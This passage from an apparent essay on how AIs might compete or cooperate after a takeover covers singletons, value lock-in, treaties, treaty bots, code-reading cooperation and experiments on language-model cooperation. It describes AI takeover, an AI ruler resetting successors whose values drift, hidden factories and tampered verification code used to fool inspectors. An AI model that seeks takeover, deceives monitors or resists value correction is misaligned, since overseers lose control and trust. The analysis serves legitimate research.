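The methods that keep a good singleton stable would also work for a bad one. Bostrom notes that when a single state ruins its economy, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and better ideas may come in from abroad. A singleton has no outside world to provide these corrections. He suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within its borders, so that they could learn from one another's successes. This would help against stagnation but offer little protection from a bad ruler, which could abolish the variety.

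Death has so far limited how long any dictator can rule. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. It might not need much surveillance, because a ruler that designs its citizens can make them approve of it. An AI dictator could, for example, design citizens who sincerely loved whatever music it chose.

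Death has also helped people correct mistakes. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and Forethought thinks the same may be true of moral progress. A singleton that designs every successor to agree with it may never discover its errors if a civilisation needs new minds with somewhat different values to do so.

The saved original makes this worse. Suppose the composer wrongly believes, when it takes power, that its workers feel nothing. If a later AI discovered their suffering and wanted to reduce the orchestra's budget, the original would think the later AI's values had drifted and might reset it. The original might do the same to every other AI that made the discovery.

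One answer is to lock in a procedure for revising values instead of a fixed list of them. Forethought notes that the values a singleton preserves could include a recipe for how they should develop. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome without knowing in advance what that outcome is. Such a society would plausibly face very little existential risk, have room for many moral views, and make major decisions carefully. He also discusses explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a singleton could guarantee music a share of all resources for 10,000 years and then review the decision.

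This reduces the danger from an error in the original values, but an error in the procedure could still be permanent. If the composer let only minds that already loved music take part in the review, they would be unlikely to discover that music was getting too much. After a takeover, the AI in control would also decide whether to hold a review at all.

Assadi warns that trying to stop value erosion could create serious risks, some of which would arise before any singleton existed. An AI that can already overpower everyone else can become a singleton with little fighting. If several AIs were similarly strong, one that tried to rule the others could start a war that destroyed far more than any of them would have lost to competition.

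## Agreements among many AIs

Several AIs of similar strength could avoid a war for supremacy by agreeing on how to divide the universe and how hard to compete for it. The agreement could let each devote some resources to art, play or inquiry without falling behind the others. Some rivals would have good reason to sign, but the agreement would offer others nothing they wanted.

### Races that nobody wants

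Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competitive loss. One comes from races that leave every party worse off than an alternative they could all have chosen. Suppose an AI composer and a paperclip maximiser each burn 30% of every galaxy they settle to reach the next one sooner. Neither gains on the other, and each ends up with 30% less material. If they agreed to stop, the composer could make more music and the paperclip maximiser more paperclips. An arms race works the same way, since both sides would prefer that they both had smaller arsenals and spent the savings on something else.

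The other kind of loss comes from rivals that want growth itself. A locust-like agent that burns a galaxy for speed is already doing what it likes, so the composer can't persuade it to stop by pointing out how much material they would both save. Carlsmith thinks "Meditations on Moloch" doesn't separate these two problems clearly enough. He is fairly optimistic that wasteful races can be avoided, because nobody wants the waste and better technology should make it easier to negotiate, but negotiation helps much less with rivals that want to race.

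A locust-like agent might still accept a small territory if the alternative was destruction by everyone else. But it would break the deal as soon as it was strong enough, so the others would have to guard against it indefinitely. Carlsmith proposes preventing such agents from arising or becoming powerful, for example by banning their creation or by limiting reproduction, space settlement and military power. He finds these measures frightening too, and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

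Not every agent that could sign an agreement would want it to include an allowance for music. Two composers would both gain from one, because each could keep composing without losing ground to the other. A patient paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from it and would grow more slowly. If it and a composer both limited their growth spending to 95% of output, the 120 doublings that reachable matter allows would take about 2,530 years instead of 2,400, assuming a doubling time of 20 years at full spending.

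The composer could offer the paperclip maximiser compensation, such as 52% of the final resources instead of half. The maximiser's response depends on what it expects without a deal. If it thinks the composer would stop composing and compete at full strength, it expects half and should accept 52%. If it knows the composer can't stop, it expects 98.5% and will demand nearly that much. So agents that can't postpone the activities they value need an allowance most but are in the worst position to bargain for one.

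### Why rational rivals fight

Rivals may fail to make a deal even when all of them would gain from it. Assadi explains why using the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of war. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so if they agree on who would probably win, they should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose the composer and a rival both claim 100 star systems. The rival has a 60% chance of winning a war for all of them, and fighting would use up the equivalent of 10 systems on each side. On average, war would leave the rival with the equivalent of 50 systems and the composer with 30. Any division that gives the rival between 50 and 70 systems is better for both than war.

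Private information can eliminate this range. Suppose the composer has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 70%. It expects 60 systems from war, while the rival, which doesn't know about the weapon, still expects 50. No division of 100 systems can satisfy both. The composer could reveal the weapon, but then the rival might find a way to counter it. Merely claiming to have one wouldn't help, because a composer without a weapon would make the same claim. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that weakened that ability.

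The other obstacle is that neither side may be able to commit itself to a deal. Suppose there is no secret weapon and the two agree that the rival will take 60 systems. Those systems would raise the rival's chance of winning a later war for everything to 80%. The composer could then expect only 10 systems from fighting, so the rival could demand all but 10. The composer foresees this and can expect 30 systems from fighting now, so it rejects the deal, though both would have gained from it if the rival could have bound itself to stop at 60.

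Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between AIs and humans, and argues that both obstacles are especially likely there. One reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. AIs might also have trouble judging one another's strength, although they would probably be better at it than humans.

Wealth might make peace easier. Assadi cites an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people value further gains less as they get richer, and that this outweighs the larger prize a war could bring. Suppose a war offers an AI a 60% chance of doubling its holdings and a 40% chance of losing nine tenths of them. An AI that values every galaxy equally would fight, because it would end up with 24% more on average. An AI whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth would refuse. This helps if AIs that love art are content with a moderate amount,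 but a rival that wants as many paperclips as possible would not value further gains less as it grew richer.

Communities sometimes solve such problems without a government. Assadi's example is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey, whose fishers were exhausting their waters. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, far enough apart that boats would not interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved along one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves. AIs could watch one another's borders in a similar way, but they would find it harder to see how a neighbour was using the output of its own star.

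### Bonds and treaty bots

A party can make its promise credible by handing over something valuable in advance. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. The penalty would then not depend on a violator's willingness to pay. Automated escrow services based on cryptography already exist, used mostly for ransomware and other crimes, and might one day be reliable enough for agreements between powers with no government above them.

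AIs could also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking further orders from any of the parties. In the star-system example, the composer and its rival could put a fleet of these robots on the border, with instructions to attack whoever crossed it. The rival could then take its 60 systems but could not demand more, provided that the fleet was strong enough and neither side had tampered with it.

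Tampering is a serious risk. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks harmless to experts but does something malicious. In 2015, in partnership with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it asked contestants to write software that appeared to check whether an object was a real warhead but could be made to accept a fake. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during an inspection, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

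Assadi notes that a programming language designed for mathematical verification might have prevented this trick, but that the parties could still misunderstand what they had verified. The weaker AI in a partnership would be most at risk, because the stronger one might hide something in the code that the weaker one could not find.

### Reading each other's code

An AI might even show its rivals its code, so that they could check whether it would keep its word. The simplest scheme is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If the composer and its rival both give this program control of their fleets, each can see that the other will cooperate. If either changed its program to cheat, the two would no longer match and the other's program would stop cooperating. But the scheme is fragile, because two programs that differed by a single character would fight even if neither was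 written to cheat.

A commenter on Millidge's talk points to a paper co-written by Yudkowsky about more flexible cooperation between algorithms. Suppose each program reads the other's code, looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. This seems to lead nowhere, because each program is waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem. If $\Box P$ means that a proof of $P$ exists and $\vdash$ means that something can be proved, the theorem says:

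$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of $P$, each program will find that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. $P$ is therefore true if it can be proved, and the programs can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove $P$, so both cooperate. There is no proof that a program that always attacks will cooperate, so they defend themselves against it.

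The programs can differ, and the AIs using them don't have to trust each other or want the same things. An AI composer and a paperclip maximiser could use them to keep a border treaty without agreeing about anything else. But the programs would need to be able to prove things about each other's code. Assadi doubts this will be easy if powerful AIs resemble today's neural networks, because the AIs might understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains. He adds that AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent because they want to cooperate.

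A proof about a program also covers only what that program controls. The composer might show its rival a peaceful program while a different program ran a hidden factory. To rule this out, the rival would have to inspect the composer's hardware and territory too, which might expose the weaknesses that made the composer keep secrets.

### Permanent alliances and merged goals

Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might be able to join an alliance permanently. Human allies can change sides, but an agent that could fix its own motives and let others scan its mind might be able to prove that it never would. If war broke out, rival coalitions would compete for members. Some agents that valued art could negotiate good terms with the coalition that went on to win, and they would be permanently safe because its members couldn't abandon them.

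The more a coalition needed these agents, the better the terms it would offer them. If two coalitions each held 45% of all resources and a group of composers held the remaining 10%, the composers could decide the war and ask for a lot. If one coalition already held 60%, it could win without them. Bostrom argues that less efficient agents don't have to die out in a struggle for resources, as less efficient plants might, because they can make alliances. He still considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach peace. He adds that the surviving alliance would in effect be a singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on its members.

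AIs could also combine into a single agent. Millidge says an AI that doesn't care about paperclips would not join a larger mind that does, but Byrnes replied in a comment on the talk that it might. If a staple maximiser has 1% of the bargaining power, it can merge with a paperclip maximiser into an agent that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Suppose a war between them would use up a fifth of all resources, and the staple maximiser would have a 1% chance of winning. Merging would give the staple maximiser 1% of the original resources instead of an expected 0.8%, and the paperclip maximiser 99% instead of an expected 79.2%.

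The terms of the merger need care. Let $p$ and $s$ be the shares of steel that go into paperclips and staples. If the merged agent maximises

$$0.99\,p + 0.01\,s,$$

it will make no staples at all, just as an AI that valued violins a thousandth as much as paperclips would make no violins. The staple maximiser would have surrendered for nothing. If the merged agent instead maximises

$$0.99 \ln p + 0.01 \ln s,$$

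it will use 1% of the steel for staples, because the first staples are now worth far more to it than the last paperclips. A simpler solution is to guarantee each side a share of resources. An AI that valued music would have to insist on terms like these, since a small weight in a simple sum could leave the universe silent.

Once two AIs have merged, neither can break its promise, because neither exists as a separate agent. This removes the commitment problem only if both have handed over everything they own. A staple maximiser that kept a secret fleet could merge and then attack. Bargaining power may depend on threats as well as wealth. If the paperclip maximiser could destroy half of everything the composer valued, it could demand a larger weight in the merged goals, so AIs that expected to merge might build weapons beforehand to make such threats.

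### A treaty with a 5% allowance

Suppose many AIs sign a treaty that lets each of them reinvest 95% of its output and spend the other 5% on whatever it likes. A cheat secretly reinvests the 5% as well. If cheating brings a gain of $G$ before the next inspection, inspectors catch cheats with probability $p$, and a cheat that they catch loses $F$, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$pF > G.$$

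An AI that produces 100 units a year might gain 5 units by cheating for a year. If an annual inspection has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty must be more than 50 units, or half a year's output, to deter it. If the chance is 1%, the penalty must be more than five years' output. Members could deposit this amount as a bond when they sign, so that punishing a cheat would not require a war that each member might prefer to leave to the others.

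The bond would have to rise as the members grew. After ten doublings they would produce about a thousand times as much, and a bond of 50 units would no longer deter anyone. A cheat could also reinvest what it saves and so grow faster. By the time it had doubled 20 times, an undetected cheat would be twice as large as an honest member that started at the same size.

A small cheat would still take a very long time to become dangerous to the whole group.

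| Cheat's share at the start | Doublings until it equals all other members combined |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63 |
| 1% | 133 |
| 0.1% | 199 |
| one millionth | 399 |

Reachable matter allows only about 120 doublings, so a cheat that started with 1% or less would run out of matter before it caught up. Inspectors could overlook slow cheating for generations and still correct it in time. They would need to watch the largest members more closely, because one with 10% could match the rest after 63 doublings. The same figures apply to a locust-like outsider that reinvested everything, so the members could also tolerate one for a long time if it started small and growth were its only advantage.

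A sudden military lead would not leave the other members time to respond. If a member with 0.1% of all resources invented a weapon that let one unit of attack defeat a thousand units of defence, it could fight all the others on equal terms as soon as the weapon was ready. Losing a bond wouldn't deter it, since it could take the bond back by force. The treaty would therefore depend much more on monitoring weapons than on checking whether members had spent exactly 5% of their output on music.

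An agreement among many AIs could accommodate some drives more easily than others. Making music is unlikely to lead to a superweapon, but an AI that spends its allowance on particle physics out of curiosity might discover one by accident, or might use curiosity as a cover for seeking one. The other members might ask it to publish its results, let inspectors into its laboratories or avoid certain experiments. Distance would make monitoring harder, because an AI 100 light-years away sees only what its neighbour was doing a century ago. Information that old is enough to catch a cheat that gains 5% a year on its savings, but not one that is about to finish a weapon.

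Members could also make the treaty attractive by favouring one another, like the followers of the moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton. Suppose AIs inside the treaty trade only with one another, and so do those outside. Suppose also that trade adds up to 10 percentage points to an agent's growth, in proportion to its partners' share of all resources, and that the allowance takes away 5 points. If members hold a share $x$, belonging to the treaty is better for growth when

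$$10x - 5 > 10(1-x),$$

which is true when $x$ is above 75%. Past that point, even an AI with no interest in music would join, and selection would work in the treaty's favour. Below it, members would lose ground to outsiders, so the treaty would need a large group of founders.

### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six current language models cooperate when each has a selfish reason not to. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best when only the other cooperates. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

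The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In another, players changed partners but could see their new partner's record. A third let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players used it and defect if only one did. The last let players agree on contracts that moved points between them depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

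The table gives average scores, where 0% means everyone acted selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperated. For some arrangements, the researchers also simulated 1,000 steps of selection with the replicator equation.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% | not calculated |
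| New partners, with their records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without repeated play, mediators or contracts, the newer models almost always acted selfishly. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With any of these arrangements, selection instead made cooperation nearly universal. This supports Bostrom's idea that rules can change which traits selection favors. It also suggests that unconditional generosity wouldn't survive competition for long, but cooperation that depends on what others do might.

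Contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% on average under them, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude could be too nice in these games. An AI that valued art could similarly get a poor share under a treaty that kept the peace.

The models mostly justified cooperating by saying that it was in their own interest. Self-interest is enough to keep a treaty, but the models would probably stop cooperating if cheating became profitable. The experiment's main limit is that the software enforced every contract and mediator's plan. No model could break an agreement, hide a factory or attack the mediator, so the results show what models do once the commitment problem has been solved for them. Repeated play is the most encouraging case because it needed no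 enforcer, though the players could still see exactly what their partners had done.

Other studies give reasons to doubt Millidge's hope that better memory and greater intelligence will bring more cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven openly available models in four games, varying how much history they could see from no rounds to 80. The models were told that there was about a 99% chance of another round, which should have encouraged cooperation, but longer recall weakened their intention to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, showing players more about their partners' past also made reputation less effective at encouraging cooperation.

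Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found models trained to reason were more likely to exploit others in such games. But in their own tests, newer models without reasoning were just as selfish when nothing encouraged them to cooperate. They also cite Fontana and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier models were more forgiving than humans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different developers and generations have become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate.

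Human behaviour may also be a poor guide to how AI agents would cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small models with people in repeated games, some with a fixed partner and some with changing ones. None of the models matched the human rate of cooperation in either setting.

All these models play for points over a few rounds, and most were probably trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. AIs dividing a galaxy would have much more at stake and much more time to think. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how such AIs would behave. Their clearest result is that enforceable contracts work much better than reputation alone.

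### Assadi's test

Agreement is one of three things that Assadi says could restrain competition, along with a world government and a strong defensive advantage. He wants to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss the danger, and doesn't give his own estimate of the chance that all three will fail. If the three chances of failure are equal, each must be about 21% or lower for their product to be below 1%.

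For AIs after a takeover, suppose there is a 50% chance that no single power emerges, a 50% chance that the remaining AIs then fail to coordinate, and a 20% chance that defence is not strong enough. The last figure matches Greenblatt's estimate for conflict in space. The chance that all three fail is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 5\%.$$

The second number has to be the chance that coordination fails given that no single power has emerged, and this may be higher than it first appears. Both conditions might depend on whether AIs can read one another's minds. Suppose there is an even chance that they can. If they can, the chance that no single power emerges is 30%, and the chance that coordination fails is 20%. If they can't, these chances are 70% and 80%. Each condition then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is

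$$0.5 \times (0.3 \times 0.2) + 0.5 \times (0.7 \times 0.8) = 31\%,$$

not 25%. With the same 20% for defence, the result rises from 5% to 6.2%.

Assadi also multiplies the estimate by the chance that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AIs first. After a takeover, humanity has already lost control, so only events that would destroy the AIs themselves matter. If there is a 10% chance that a war or an accident destroys them all before competition ends, the estimate falls from 6.2% to about 5.6%.

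The conditions also have to last. Assadi points out that even a world government that survived for a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left. A treaty with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each century has a 98% chance of surviving a 2,400-year race, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a million years. If territory becomes easy to defend once every star has an owner, the treaty needs to last only until then. Otherwise, the AIs will have to keep renewing it for as long as they want to pursue art, play or inquiry.
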